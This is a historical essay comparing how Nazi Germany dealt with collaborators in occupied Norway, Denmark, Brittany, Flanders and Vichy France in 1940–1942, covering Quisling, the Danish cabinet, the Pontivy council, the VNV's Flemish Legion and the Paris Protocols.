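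Quisling now met his party's ministers every Thursday, from mid-October in the abandoned prime minister's office, but had no formal influence over their work, according to the Norwegian Government's *Illegal ministers in Oslo 1940-1942*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes him as head of the cabinet under Terboven in these months, which does not fit a cabinet without a leading minister. His party gained more than he did. It was now the only legal party and controlled most ministries, and by the end of the war it had grown to about 50,000 members. Terboven also declared that Norway's only road to freedom and independence went "through Nasjonal Samling", but he did not say how long this would take or what post Quisling would eventually hold. Quisling did not receive the title of minister president until February 1942.

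Germany lost cooperation because of the arrangement. In April the Supreme Court's judges had set up a civil administration that Germany could work with. In December they resigned in protest at interference with the law by the Germans and Quisling's party.

### The Danish bargain

Denmark gave in within hours of the German invasion on 9 April. King Christian X and the government of Thorvald Stauning, a Social Democrat, protested but ordered an end to resistance in return for German assurances about the country's territory, independence and internal government. They had almost no means of defending a small, flat country that shared a land border with Germany. The main opposition parties joined the cabinet, so it represented most of the electorate.

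Germany dealt with the Danes through its envoy in Copenhagen, Cecil von Renthe-Fink, much as it would have dealt with a foreign state, instead of sending a Reichskommissar. The Danish government introduced no laws against Jews. In exchange, Germany got a quiet base on the way to Norway and large deliveries of food without having to administer the country. It paid for much of this with credit from the Danish central bank that it never repaid.

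Germany's promise not to interfere began to fail within six months. Documents printed by the Danish parliament, Folketinget (1954), record German demands between October 1940 and January 1941 concerning John Christmas Møller, the Conservative minister of trade, and Hans Hedtoft Hansen, a Social Democratic member of parliament. Christmas Møller left the cabinet in October. In December Renthe-Fink telegraphed Berlin about a speech Christmas Møller had made in Copenhagen, and Christmas Møller soon had to leave parliament too. In 1941 the Danish government had communists arrested at Germany's request, although the constitution protected them, and signed the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against international communism.

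The Danish ministers knew that a German demand for a minister's removal was hard to reconcile with Germany's promise to stay out of Danish internal affairs. They calculated that it was better to lose a colleague or a principle than the whole arrangement. They could also threaten to resign, which would have forced Germany to run Denmark itself. Quisling could make no such threat, because his departure in April had solved a problem for the Germans.

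Denmark had a Nazi party, led by Frits Clausen, a doctor from the borderland with Germany. The party received German money and had won three seats in parliament in 1939, whereas Quisling's party never won any. Clausen expected the occupation to bring him to power. German officials found him useful mainly as a threat, because the cabinet would concede a good deal to keep Danish Nazis out.

Clausen's best chance of entering government came in the autumn of 1942. Hitler took offence at King Christian's curt reply to a birthday telegram, recalled Renthe-Fink and replaced him with Werner Best, a senior SS officer. Hitler wanted a more compliant government that included Danish Nazis. Best had the prime minister, Vilhelm Buhl, replaced by the foreign minister, Erik Scavenius, who had long argued for accommodating Germany. This plainly breached the assurance of April 1940. But Best left Clausen's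 party out because the other parties would not have served with it. In March 1943 he let the Danes hold a parliamentary election. Almost 90 per cent of voters took part, and about two per cent of them chose Clausen's party.

The bargain ended in the summer of 1943. Sabotage increased, and in August strikes spread through the provincial towns. On 28 August Germany demanded that the government declare a state of emergency, ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The ministers refused. The next day the German army imposed martial law and disarmed the Danish forces, while the Danish navy scuttled many of its ships. The cabinet stopped functioning, and the permanent heads of the ministries ran the administration.

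The German demand for Danish death sentences went well beyond anything the government had accepted in 1940, though a German official could have argued that the Danes had stopped keeping their side of the bargain, since the assurances had depended on order in the country. In October the German police tried to round up the country's Jews, whom the cabinet had so far protected. Most escaped to Sweden. Clausen did not get office even then, because Best preferred to work through the civil servants.

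### Whom Germany chose to reward

Norway and Denmark are not perfectly comparable, and Germany's apparent preference for Danish democrats over Norwegian fascists partly reflected who was available. The Danish ministers were still in Copenhagen when the fighting stopped, whereas the Norwegian government had left its capital and was at war. Norway also had a long Atlantic coast that Britain might attack, so German commanders had more reason to want direct control there.

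But the order of Germany's choices in Norway suggests that German officials there, as in Denmark, valued people whom others would obey more than people who agreed with Nazi ideas. Germany approached the lawful government first, turned to Quisling when that failed, replaced him with a council chosen by judges, and then spent the summer trying to obtain a government from the Storting. It gave Quisling's party a monopoly only after every better-connected partner had refused or failed to agree.

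Quisling's loyalty and his friends in Berlin saved his career, though they did not get him a government in 1940. Terboven would probably have been glad to be rid of him that summer, but Rosenberg and Raeder pleaded his case and Hitler kept him. The Danish ministers, most of whom disliked Nazism, kept their government for more than three years by keeping order and supplying food. They lost it when they could no longer maintain order on terms they were willing to accept.

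## Summer 1940: Breton and Flemish nationalists ask for states of their own

Breton nationalists in France and Flemish nationalists in Belgium wanted Germany to break up the states they lived in, whereas the Danish ministers in April 1940 had a working state and wanted Germany to leave it alone. By late June the nationalists had some reason for hope, because German troops had defeated both France and Belgium and held all of Brittany, the Celtic peninsula in north-west France, and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium.

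### Breton nationalists and German intelligence

The Breton National Party (PNB), founded in 1931, had very few members. François Debauvais led it, and Olier Mordrel, an architect and a general's son, was its most brilliant and quarrelsome writer. Mordrel admired Germany and tried to give the party a Breton version of the Nazi programme. In 1936 he started a journal, later renamed *Peuples et Frontières*, that attacked Europe's post-war borders. In a study also titled *Peuples et Frontières*, Carney (2021) counts only seventy-two subscribers, most of them Breton activists.

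The Abwehr, German military intelligence, took an interest in them all the same. One of its informants, a young German named Gerhard von Tevenar, went to Paris in the mid-1930s to contact France's national minorities. He found a place in a Black Forest sanatorium for Debauvais, who was ill, in exchange for information about French naval installations. Between 1935 and 1937 the Abwehr gave the party more than 30,000 francs.

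Célestin Lainé, who ran a secret armed group modelled on the Irish Republican Army, also obtained weapons. According to Broderick's *The Breton Movement and the German Occupation 1940-44*, Lainé's follower Alan Heusaff later described two and a half tons of German arms and explosives reaching Brittany on the eve of the war. Germany was helping to make trouble for a country it expected to fight. Neither Carney nor Broderick records any German promise about Brittany's future.

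### Pontivy, July 1940

Mordrel and Debauvais went to Germany when war broke out, and in May 1940 a French military court sentenced both to death in their absence. They returned after the German victory. The Germans let the nationalists look for Bretons among the French prisoners of war, and on 29 June a convoy of freed men reached the castle of Pontivy, a town of about 9,000 people in the middle of Brittany. Estimates of their number range from 58 to nearly a hundred. Many went home, and Frélaut, in *L'opposition des Pontivyens au «conseil national breton», juillet-août 1940*, finds that about thirty were left four days later.

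On 3 July Mordrel, Debauvais, Lainé and a fourth leader, Marcel Guieysse, set up a Breton National Council in the castle courtyard and issued a declaration calling for a Breton state. The local police commissioner counted about fifty people there. That evening the nationalists marched through the town behind bagpipes, and a crowd followed them, booing and singing the Marseillaise. Mordrel, who remembered a woman in a traditional Breton headdress screaming French patriotism at them, wrote that "at bottom, we were appalled."

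For the first few weeks the Germans protected the council but did not recognise it as a government. A German propaganda official saw the men in the castle every day. German censors stopped the bishop of Vannes from printing a fellow bishop's condemnation of separatism. On 14 July, a national holiday the Germans had forbidden the French to celebrate, the nationalists launched a weekly newspaper, *L'Heure bretonne*, with a print run of 50,000.

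But Germany already had a French government to deal with. Under the armistice of 22 June, Pétain's government kept its officials in the occupied zone and told them to cooperate with the German army. In Brittany, the Germans could therefore rely on experienced prefects, the government's chief officials in each department. At the same time, the Germans also sheltered a council that wanted to replace the prefects.

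The two arrangements came into conflict at the end of July. The nationalists seized and beat a nineteen-year-old during a quarrel over French flags, and on the 29th at least 2,000 people besieged the castle. Shots from inside slightly wounded four people before German soldiers with fixed bayonets dispersed the crowd. The prefect, Henri Piton, told the German commander in Vannes that he was ready to clear the castle and arrest the nationalists himself. The commander asked him to leave the matter to the Germans. Piton reported all this to his government on 1 August.

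The Germans first requisitioned the castle for a "school of interpreters", the official name for Lainé's group. By 9 August the nationalists had moved to a manor in the countryside. On 21 August the Germans let the parish priest have the castle back, provided nobody held political meetings there.

Frélaut's explanation is that the Germans had begun to see how unpopular separatism was and how little they would gain from a Breton state. Vichy gave them another reason. Abetz, who had received Mordrel's journal before the war, had no interest in helping the Bretons. By the time Pétain met Hitler at Montoire in October, supporting a Breton state would have offended a government offering to cooperate on behalf of all France. Germany also already held the Breton ports. Neither Frélaut nor Carney cites an order to drop the Bretons for Vichy's sake, so the connection is a strong inference from timing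 and German interests.

### What the Bretons kept

The Germans continued to tolerate the party and its newspaper. They also financed much of a revival of Breton-language culture, and Brittany got its first Breton-language radio station. Some nationalists received more personal favours. In August two of them drove drunk around Pontivy, threatening people with a revolver, and then stole a halberd from another castle. French gendarmes arrested them, but a German officer took them to Rennes. Carney concludes that the Germans supported the party only enough for it to spread propaganda and supply agents against the Resistance.

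No German authority is known to have promised the nationalists a state, though they had hoped for one and could fairly feel that Germany had used them. German agents had paid them for years, and the army had freed prisoners at their request and guarded their council for a month before moving it out. They also had almost no popular support to offer Germany. Frélaut puts the active nationalists in Pontivy at about ten, and the crowds against them included both priests and communists. German protection made the nationalists even less popular.

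The Breton nationalists' lack of support only partly explains why Germany did not give them a state. The Ustaše were also a small movement, yet Germany gave them Croatia less than a year later. Hitler was then breaking up Yugoslavia and had no better-supported partner in Croatia, whereas in France he had a cooperative government under the popular Marshal Pétain. With a larger following, the Breton nationalists would probably have won more concessions from Germany, but a state would still have been very unlikely.

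Lainé responded by putting his armed group at the service of the SD, the SS security service, in a formal agreement with its chief in Rennes on 11 November 1943. After an assassin shot the nationalist priest Yann-Vari Perrot in December, the group took the name Bezen Perrot in his memory. It had about 80 members, who wore Waffen-SS uniforms from March 1944. They guarded German installations and helped the SD arrest resistance members and Jews. Broderick, drawing on the historian Kristian Hamon, also lists killings in which they supported the SS in summer 1944, including those of some 31 people from Locminé on 3 July.

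Heusaff, who became a lieutenant in the unit, later told Broderick that the Bretons gave the Germans military help in exchange for help promoting the Breton language. The arrangement included no political concessions. In May 1944 Ludwig Mühlhausen, a professor of Celtic serving as an SS officer, reported on how to recruit more Bretons for the Waffen-SS. He wrote that Germany could promise them nothing for the future, neither a special status within France nor even protection for their culture, and he doubted that recruiting could succeed without such an incentive.

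Shown this report decades later, Heusaff replied that it agreed with what he and his comrades had known at the time, that the Germans were waiting for the war to end before they settled anything. Lainé's men therefore knew that Germany had promised them nothing when they helped the SS hunt other Bretons. That autumn they retreated to Germany with the German army.

### The VNV's offer and the first refusals

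Flemish nationalism had a far larger following than Breton nationalism. The Vlaamsch Nationaal Verbond (VNV, "Flemish National League") held seats in the Belgian parliament before the war. Its leader, Staf De Clercq, wanted to dissolve Belgium and unite Flanders with the Netherlands in an authoritarian "Greater Netherlands". This aim made the VNV an awkward partner for Nazis who regarded Flemings as lost Germans.

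On 14 May 1940, four days after the German invasion, most of the party's leaders agreed that there must be "no second activism", meaning that they must not repeat the Flemish collaboration of the First World War. De Clercq had been in secret contact with the Abwehr for years and did not keep to this agreement for long. On 3 June he met General von Falkenhausen and Eggert Reeder, the heads of the new military administration. They told him that Hitler would decide the political future of Flanders, and only after the war.

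De Clercq offered his party's services in a memorandum that he probably wrote soon after this meeting, according to *Greep naar de macht*, De Wever's (1994) history of the party. He therefore seems to have made the offer after hearing that he would get no political guarantee. He asked for an independent Flanders, including Brussels and the Flemish part of northern France, as a step towards the Greater Netherlands. The Walloons, Belgium's French speakers, might move to France, or Flemings might colonise their land. He also wanted reliable Flemings in local government, the police and the broadcasting service.

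The military administration could give De Clercq posts without settling the future of Belgium. This was the only part of the programme it ever acted on, and it was slow to do even that. The party newspaper, *Volk en Staat*, reappeared on 12 June but could not at first mention the party. The military administration also banned a manifesto on the union of Flanders and the Netherlands that De Clercq had prepared for 11 July, the Flemish national day.

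### The release of the Flemish prisoners

On 14 July Hitler put off the final decision on Belgium and ordered preferential treatment for the Flemings in the meantime. For most families the important part was the return of prisoners of war. The Germans had taken about 225,000 Belgian soldiers to camps in Germany. They sent most of the Flemings home over the following months but kept most of the French speakers, of whom about 65,000 were still prisoners in 1945. King Leopold asked for the release of these men at Berchtesgaden, without success.

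The release of Flemish prisoners of war was probably the most valuable thing Germany gave the Flemings during the occupation, but the VNV did not earn it. Hitler gave the order three days after the date of the banned manifesto, when the party had no privileged position with the occupier. Germany released the men because they were Flemish, whatever they thought of Germany or De Clercq. The policy was meant to divide Belgians and win Flemish goodwill, and Hitler did not need an agreement with a party for that.

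### De Clercq's speech of 10 November 1940

By October the Germans had twice rejected the VNV's political requests, yet they were appointing its members to some of the highest posts in the country. Gerard Romsee, one of its most capable politicians, became acting governor of Limburg province and stopped attending meetings of the party leadership. De Clercq also had a new rival in the Flemish branch of the SS, formed by radicals who wanted Flanders to join the German Reich. In September Hitler had received Mussert, De Clercq's Dutch counterpart, and De Clercq may have feared that he was missing his chance.

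Reeder disliked the Flemish SS too, because he could not control it. That month he negotiated with De Clercq and persuaded him to put aside much of the party's old programme, including public demands for a Greater Netherlands. Reeder claimed he had applied no noticeable pressure, but De Wever finds this unlikely.

On 10 November De Clercq told party officials in Brussels not to expect him to talk about borders, because Germany, as the victor, would draw them. He told his followers to trust him as he trusted Hitler. He also boasted that without the VNV, thousands more Flemish and German soldiers would have died in May. The boast alluded to a secret party network in the Belgian army and came close to a public confession of treason. After that, few Belgians outside the party would have wanted him as a partner.

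When he gave the speech, De Clercq had no written promise about Flanders and had never met Hitler. He had some posts for his members, which the Germans could take back, and an understanding with Reeder, who had no authority over the future of Flanders. In his draft he wrote of establishing "the National Socialist order in Flanders", but the censors made him change this to "the new order".

After the war Hendrik Elias, a leading moderate in the party, said he had protested about the boast. But no prominent member broke with De Clercq over it, and Elias became mayor of Ghent in December 1940. That same month the party's leaders sent Hitler a memorandum through a Nazi Party official in Belgium. They still named union with the Netherlands as their ideal, but added that it was not for them to decide. De Wever doubts that Hitler ever saw it.

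### Posts without promises

The speech did bring rewards. Senior civil servants called secretaries-general were running the Belgian ministries while the ministers were abroad, and in April 1941 Romsee became secretary-general for the interior. Many lower-level appointments followed. In May the military administration pushed two smaller movements into the VNV: Verdinaso, which was already falling apart, and the Flemish wing of Rex, Léon Degrelle's party. De Wever describes this official merger as the VNV absorbing the other two.

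These appointments gave the VNV considerable influence over the Belgian administration, which it had long wanted. Reeder got cooperative officials without having to find Germans for the work. But every appointment also tied the party more closely to an occupation that most Flemings came to hate.

Yet Reeder's administration refused to give the VNV a monopoly of politics in Flanders, or even to let it call itself the National Socialist Movement of Flanders. According to *Greep naar de macht*, the name would have suggested that the party was to govern the country, and the military administration wanted to keep that question open until Hitler decided. By August 1941 the lack of any German promise about Flemish territory had helped cause a crisis of confidence among the party's leaders.

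### The contract for the Flemish Legion

The SS was far more hostile to De Clercq than Reeder was. In January 1941 Reinhard Heydrich, who directed the SS's policy in the occupied countries, described De Clercq to Ribbentrop as a stupid, clerical and essentially anti-German puppet. Heydrich thought Germany could support only a movement that clearly wanted a Greater Germany.

De Clercq believed he could overcome this hostility by supplying soldiers. In March he offered to raise a Flemish unit for the German army, but the high command replied that Flemings could fight only in the Waffen-SS. On 20 April he ordered his party to recruit for it. He told his officials he had certain assurances, though De Wever finds that he had no concrete promise. He seems to have hoped the SS would put its Flemish branch under his control. On 1 September the SS made that branch part of the German SS instead.

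By then De Clercq had, for once, obtained written promises from the Germans. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the VNV helped raise a Flemish Legion for the eastern front. On 2 August 1941 De Clercq signed a contract with Karl Leib, the SS recruiting officer, who agreed that VNV members would serve together in their own companies, under party officers where possible. De Clercq would have a say in choosing the commander, and the men would have a Catholic chaplain.

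The SS did not keep to the contract. The commander of the training camp said he knew nothing of it and assigned the volunteers to another unit. When more than half of them refused, he put the objectors in the Dutch legion. German officers found the clause about the chaplain especially funny because the Waffen-SS had no chaplains. None ever joined the men. Gottlob Berger, the head of SS recruiting, had the Legion re-established in September, mainly because he did not want Flemings and Dutchmen serving together. When it left for the front, it had 25 German officers and 14 Flemish ones, most of whom lacked the training for their posts.

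An SS officer had signed the terms, so this was a breach, unlike the refusal of a Flemish state. De Wever, in *„Rebellen" an der Ostfront*, found no evidence that Leib was acting on Berger's instructions. Leib may have put in writing whatever would get the recruits to enlist and left his successor to deal with the consequences. A Flemish doctor who came home from the camp warned De Clercq that if he kept sending men, the party could no longer claim to be the innocent victim of a fraud. De Clercq complained to the Germans but kept recruiting, partly because he feared that the Flemish SS would benefit if he stopped.

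The VNV leader Staf De Clercq died in October 1942, and Hendrik Elias succeeded him. In May 1943 Himmler dissolved the Flemish Legion and transferred its men to a Waffen-SS brigade without consulting Elias. On 14 August Elias broke off all cooperation with the SS, a step De Wever considers unique in occupied Europe. He continued to work with the military administration.

### How the SS built up DeVlag

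By then the SS had its own political movement in Flanders. DeVlag, short for the German-Flemish Working Community, began as a cultural association before the war. Rolf Wilkening, a member who became head of culture in the German propaganda office in Belgium, revived its magazine in August 1940. De Wever notes that its Flemish leader, Jef Van de Wiele, did not have the military administration's permission. The VNV saw no threat in this and encouraged its members to join, hoping to gain control of the association. They accounted for much of DeVlag's early growth.

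In May 1941 Wilkening held secret talks in Berlin and brought DeVlag under SS protection. Van de Wiele then turned it into a political movement that wanted Germany to annex Flanders, a step Hitler decreed in 1944. In October 1942 Berger told Van de Wiele to expand DeVlag in every way. By the end of the year Van de Wiele had thanked Himmler and Berger for their support and claimed that DeVlag had grown from 75 local cells to 325.

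The SS could now do without the VNV, and it had less reason to make concessions to Flemish nationalists when other Flemings were asking for annexation. Reeder still needed the party's officials, but he could not protect it from Himmler. Elias later argued that he had not dissolved the party because thousands of its members were too deeply compromised to turn back, and many would have joined DeVlag and the SS. He also recalled in *Greep naar de macht* that Germany was the only power with which the VNV could negotiate.

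## Vichy's search for a peace settlement, June 1940 to early 1942

Pétain's government had far more to offer Germany in the summer of 1940 than the Breton or Flemish nationalists did. It still had a powerful navy, an empire in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and the officials whom German commanders needed to run the occupied north. In return it wanted a peace treaty that would leave France and its empire intact and give the country a respected place in a German-led Europe. Until a treaty was signed, it wanted to pay less for the occupation, move people and goods more freely between the occupied and unoccupied zones, and get its prisoners of war back.

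### The armistice of 22 June 1940

Pétain formed his government on the night of 16 June 1940 and immediately asked Germany for terms for both an armistice and peace. Germany offered only an armistice. Hitler deliberately kept the terms fairly moderate, according to Böhme's *Deutschland und Frankreich im Zweiten Weltkrieg 1940 — 1944* (1966). Böhme, a general who served as chief of staff of the German commission that supervised the armistice, says Hitler did so because he hoped Britain would make peace once it was alone, and because he wanted to keep the French fleet and colonies out of British hands. Occupying the whole country would also have taken a great many troops, according to *Robert O. Paxton, 'Vichy France'*, a University of Sydney review of Paxton's 1972 book.

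The French ministers had privately decided to reject any demand for the fleet or for the occupation of colonies, but Hitler asked for neither. In Article 8 of the armistice, printed in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice* (1940), Germany "solemnly" declared that it did not intend to use the French fleet in the war, except for guarding the coast and sweeping mines, and would not claim it when peace was made. Article 3 allowed the French government to move to Paris if it wished and guaranteed it the help it needed to govern from there.

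Most of the other articles favoured Germany. Its troops would occupy the north and the whole Atlantic coast, behind what became known as the demarcation line, and French officials there would have to carry out the orders of German commanders. France would have to pay for the upkeep of the occupying troops, though Article 18 named no sum, and French prisoners of war would stay in captivity until peace was concluded. Under Article 24 the armistice would last until a peace treaty, but Germany could end it at any time if France failed to meet its obligations. France had no matching right, and no article set a date for peace talks.

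Germany therefore got the security it wanted at once, while France had to wait for a peace treaty that Germany could delay indefinitely. General Keitel refused to bargain over the text of the armistice but assured the French several times that Germany could take account of their wishes when it applied the terms. Many people in France expected Britain to give up soon, so they did not expect a long wait. The armistice preamble did contain a warning that the future peace would make good the wrongs done to Germany by force.

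The armistice did not mention Alsace and Lorraine, the border provinces that Germany had lost in 1918. Germany appointed Nazi governors there and moved its customs border to the old frontier on 24 July. Vichy protested, with good reason, that this violated the armistice, but did not make it the decisive issue. The German Interior Ministry drafted a plan to take all French territory north and east of a line from the mouth of the Somme to Geneva and replace the French inhabitants with German settlers. Hitler never committed to the plan, but he stopped refugees from returning across that line until the need for miners and farm workers made the ban unworkable in 1941.

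### Three policies at Vichy

Vichy's leaders disagreed about how to deal with Germany. General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, wanted France to carry out the armistice, concede nothing more, and secretly rebuild its strength to fight again. Pierre Laval, a former prime minister who was now Pétain's deputy, thought Germany had won and France should side with it early. Otherwise, he thought, Germany and Britain might reach a compromise that left France worse off. Pétain preferred to wait until the outcome of the war was clearer.

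A British attack gave Laval's policy its first opportunity. Britain did not trust Germany's pledge about the French fleet, and on 3 July the Royal Navy shelled French warships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing about 1,300 sailors. Hitler suspended the fleet's disarmament so that it could defend itself, but on 15 July he asked for air bases in Morocco in return. He had no right to them under the armistice, and Pétain replied that this would require political negotiations. Hitler did not pursue the request because he did not yet want to discuss a settlement with France.

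### The meeting at Montoire

By September 1940 Britain was still fighting, and German commanders had become interested in French Africa. General Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French from London, had won over most of French Equatorial Africa. In late September Vichy's garrison at Dakar, in West Africa, drove off a British fleet carrying his troops. The German navy and the high command's operations staff argued that Vichy could hold its colonies against Britain and perhaps provide bases there. They accepted that Germany would have to offer France a better peace in return.

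Hitler wanted the bases but was reluctant to make concessions to France in return. Mussolini was claiming Nice, Corsica, Tunisia and other French territory, and Hitler had promised to support him. Hitler also still hoped for an agreement with Britain, and French land and colonies would be useful to him if he reached one.

Hitler saw Laval on 22 October 1940 and both Laval and Pétain at Montoire two days later. *The Unpublished Diary of Pierre Laval* (Laval, 1948) gives Laval's side of these conversations. He wrote it in prison in 1945, without access to his papers, to defend himself at his treason trial. He recalls that Abetz had promised him a meeting with Ribbentrop and told him only on the road that he was going to see Hitler. Laval says he told Hitler that "anything may be possible" if Germany offered a just peace. By his account, Hitler replied that he did not want a peace of vengeance,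 but warned that if Britain offered a compromise he would not make Germans suffer to spare France. Laval also recalls that Hitler used the word "collaboration" without defining it.

Accounts differ on how much Pétain agreed to. DBNL's *Pétain houdt de boot af*, a Dutch chronicle entry, reports that Hitler wanted French troops in Africa and French submarines to fight the British, and offered a share of the spoils. Pétain pleaded that France was exhausted and asked for prisoners to be sent home, but agreed in principle to cooperate. According to Böhme, the two men barely touched on military cooperation. He thinks Pétain wanted better relations with the occupier while he waited to see who would win. Pétain did not get the guarantee for the French empire that he had hoped for. Vichy's official statement, quoted by a British minister in Hansard (1940), mentioned only a general discussion, in particular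 of "the means of reconstructing peace".

Pétain's radio speech a few days after the Montoire meeting committed him publicly to collaboration before Germany had agreed to anything. De Clercq made the same mistake in Brussels two weeks after the meeting.

Hitler travelled on to Florence, where on 28 October he assured Mussolini again that he supported Italy's claims on France. Ribbentrop found excuses not to meet Laval. Germany refused to lower the occupation costs, relax the demarcation line or return the two northern departments that it governed from Brussels. It also kept the French government from moving to Paris or Versailles, in breach of Article 3 of the armistice, which explicitly allowed the move to Paris.

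The worst setback came in Lorraine. Within days of Montoire, its Nazi governor, Josef Bürckel, announced that he would immediately expel about 100,000 French-speaking inhabitants to the unoccupied zone. Vichy protested, and Abetz and the German military authorities in France tried to stop or at least soften the expulsions, but Hitler approved them. He had promised Pétain nothing about Lorraine, but he was willing to damage the policy he had just launched for the sake of a province he already controlled.

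The French still went further. On 29 November and 10 December, Laval, war minister General Charles Huntziger and navy minister Admiral François Darlan met General Walter Warlimont of the German high command at the embassy in Paris. The French said they were willing to retake Equatorial Africa from de Gaulle and even considered attacking British colonies in West Africa. Laval added that the French public would need to see political concessions first. Abetz had no authority to offer any and could only pass the request to Berlin.

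### From Laval to Darlan

Pétain dismissed Laval on 13 December 1940 and had him placed under guard at his country house. Laval blamed Darlan's ambition, and recalled Pétain complaining that he never knew what bad news Laval would bring back from Paris. Defense Media Network attributes the dismissal to Laval's failure to win any relief from the armistice or prevent the annexation of Lorraine. In Böhme's account, the other ministers distrusted Laval's policy and his habit of dealing with Abetz alone, and persuaded Pétain to dismiss him. These explanations are compatible, since Laval's colleagues had more reason to distrust his private negotiations when they produced no results.

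Hitler took Laval's dismissal as a personal insult. He had just arranged to return the ashes of Napoleon's son to Paris as a gesture of goodwill. Abetz drove to Vichy with an escort of armoured cars and demanded that Laval return to the government. Pétain put him off on nearly every point, though the French released Laval, who left with Abetz. By early February Hitler had lost interest and told Abetz to stop insisting.

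Neither government trusted the other even before the dismissal. On 10 December, while Warlimont was still negotiating in Paris, Hitler signed an order for Operation Attila, a plan to seize the unoccupied zone if French Africa went over to the enemy. At about the time of Montoire, Pétain's unofficial envoy, Professor Louis Rougier, was in London discussing the British blockade and the safety of the French colonies.

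Darlan became head of the government under Pétain in February 1941 and tried to revive the policy of Montoire. He had French factories take German arms orders and let German inspectors replace Italians in Morocco. In April, with his approval, a group of younger ministers and officials sent Abetz a detailed plan for France's part in Hitler's new Europe. Hitler did not answer it. He had instructed German officials in February that the armistice was the only basis for relations with France. Germany accepted Darlan's concessions and gave almost nothing in return.

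### The Paris Protocols

A revolt in Iraq changed Hitler's attitude. In May 1941 Iraqi nationalists fighting the British asked Germany for help, and the most practical route for German aircraft was through Syria, which France governed. On 6 May Darlan agreed to let the aircraft land there and to send the Iraqis weapons from French stocks, and this time Germany offered something in return.

Hitler received Darlan at Berchtesgaden on 11 and 12 May. He threatened to break up France if it was hostile and offered it a milder peace if it helped Germany. He said he would match each valuable French concession with a German one, but he no longer spoke of an alliance. Darlan returned satisfied and told his cabinet, "My choice is made: it is collaboration."

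Darlan and Warlimont then negotiated three military agreements, known as the Paris Protocols, and signed them with Abetz on 27 and 28 May. The protocols and the agreement of 6 May together set out the following bargain.

| France was to provide | Germany was to provide |
|---|---|
| **Syria:** landing rights for German aircraft, and weapons for the Iraqi rebels | A cut in occupation costs from 20 to 15 million Reichsmarks a day, easier travel between the zones and the release of some prisoners |
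| **Tunisia:** a supply route for German troops in Libya, by French ship from Toulon to Bizerta and then overland | Permission to strengthen French forces in Africa |
| **West Africa:** a base at Dakar for German submarines and merchant ships, and later for warships and aircraft | More French forces for the defence of the colonies, with a view to retaking Equatorial Africa |
| **Risk of war:** acceptance that these measures might lead to fighting with Britain | Political and economic concessions large enough to justify that risk to the French public, before the West African measures began |

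The last row describes a supplementary protocol that Darlan had insisted on and Abetz also signed. The protocol did not specify the concessions, so each government could later decide for itself whether Germany had offered enough.

The cut in costs was the easiest part to measure. Germany had used an ultimatum to impose the charge of 20 million Reichsmarks a day in 1940. It had also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, a rate that favoured German buyers. The sums were therefore:

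- before the cut, 20 million × 20 = 400 million francs a day, or 146 billion francs a year;
- after the cut, 15 million × 20 = 300 million francs a day, or 109.5 billion francs a year.

France saved 100 million francs a day. This was a real concession, although France still paid much more than the upkeep of the occupying troops, which was all that Article 18 required.

### What each side delivered

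France carried out the Syrian part almost in full. About a hundred German aircraft flew through Syria to Iraq, and several trainloads of French weapons and supplies followed. In return, Germany reduced the occupation costs and eased traffic between the zones. But the Iraqi revolt collapsed at the end of May, and on 8 June British and Free French troops invaded Syria. Vichy's soldiers fought them for five weeks before their commander, General Henri Dentz, signed an armistice on 14 July. Vichy lost Syria and Lebanon because it had helped Germany there.

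The Tunisian and West African parts did not go into effect as agreed. Weygand, who had left the cabinet in September 1940 to take charge of French Africa, came to Vichy on 2 June and refused to carry them out. Darlan wavered, then used the supplementary protocol to gain time. On 7 June he gave Abetz a list of political demands that amounted to most of a peace treaty. Weygand and his allies were pleased because they were certain Germany would refuse. On 14 July Darlan went further and asked Germany and Italy to replace the armistice with preliminary peace treaties.

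By then Hitler had invaded the Soviet Union. Darlan thought Germany would offer more for French help now that it was fighting in the east. But Hitler expected to defeat the Soviet Union quickly and thought Britain would then be lost too, so he saw no reason to give France anything. Ribbentrop had decided within days of the signing not to apply the protocols, though the German high command kept trying to open the Tunisian route.

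Neither government ratified the text, and it is hard to say that either broke it. Vichy demanded concessions it expected Germany to refuse, and Germany had no intention of making serious ones. Germany still got part of what it had wanted in Tunisia. During the second half of 1941 Darlan sold it guns, ammunition, vehicles, food and fuel from North African stocks, which crossed the Tunisian border to General Rommel's army in Libya. Darlan meant the sales to prove French goodwill, but they also gave Hitler less reason to offer political concessions.

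### The winter of 1941 to 1942

Relations worsened that autumn. French communists began killing German soldiers, and on Hitler's orders the occupation authorities shot hostages, most of whom had been in prison long before the attacks. Pétain protested and in October considered offering himself as a hostage. Abetz and the German military commander in France advised Hitler against the shootings, without success.

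On 12 November Pétain complained to Abetz about the harshness of the occupation. Abetz replied that any relief depended on Weygand's removal. Darlan had also been trying to get rid of Weygand, and on 18 November Pétain recalled him. Germany had secured the removal of the protocols' most determined opponent before giving anything in return.

Pétain and Darlan sought concessions in return for French collaboration when they met Göring at Saint-Florentin in Burgundy on 1 December 1941. Göring refused to accept Pétain's written list of requests and asked him which of their countries had won the war. In January 1942 Abetz returned from a visit to Hitler and talked to French ministers about a favourable peace if France entered the war on Germany's side, but the German government made no offer. Darlan had gained little from a year of collaboration when Laval replaced him as head of the government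 in April.

### Laval's defence and Paxton's reply

Laval argued in 1945 that France had not chosen collaboration. He wrote that he had joined the government after the armistice, and that Article 3 of the agreement already required French officials to "collaborate" with the Germans. Article 3 did require this, but only of officials in the occupied zone. Laval also discussed attacks on British colonies in Africa, which the article did not oblige him to do.

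Laval had a better argument for talking to Hitler, which was that France had no other way to limit German demands. German troops had plundered northern France between 1914 and 1918, and in 1940 they could have done the same in most of the country. Laval claimed one success at Montoire. He believed his conversation there had helped persuade Hitler to reject the Spanish dictator Franco's claim to part of French Morocco the next day. Hitler may well have wanted to keep Vichy loyal in Africa, but his assurances to Mussolini that same week suggest that he had not accepted Laval's case for the French empire.

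For about 25 years after the war, many French people accepted a version of this defence. White's *France Under Occupation* describes how they remembered Pétain as the "shield" that had protected France from the worst of the occupation and de Gaulle as its "sword". Robert Aron's standard history of 1954 relied mainly on transcripts of the trials at which Vichy's leaders had justified themselves. Paxton told Dawsey that he could test their claims because he also had the German records that Allied forces had captured.

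Those records led Paxton to conclude that Vichy earnestly sought cooperation and that Germany was indifferent to it for about the first two years. Vichy repeatedly approached Germany first, when Germany was not demanding a partnership. The approaches of 1941 support his conclusion, especially the April plan that Hitler did not answer.

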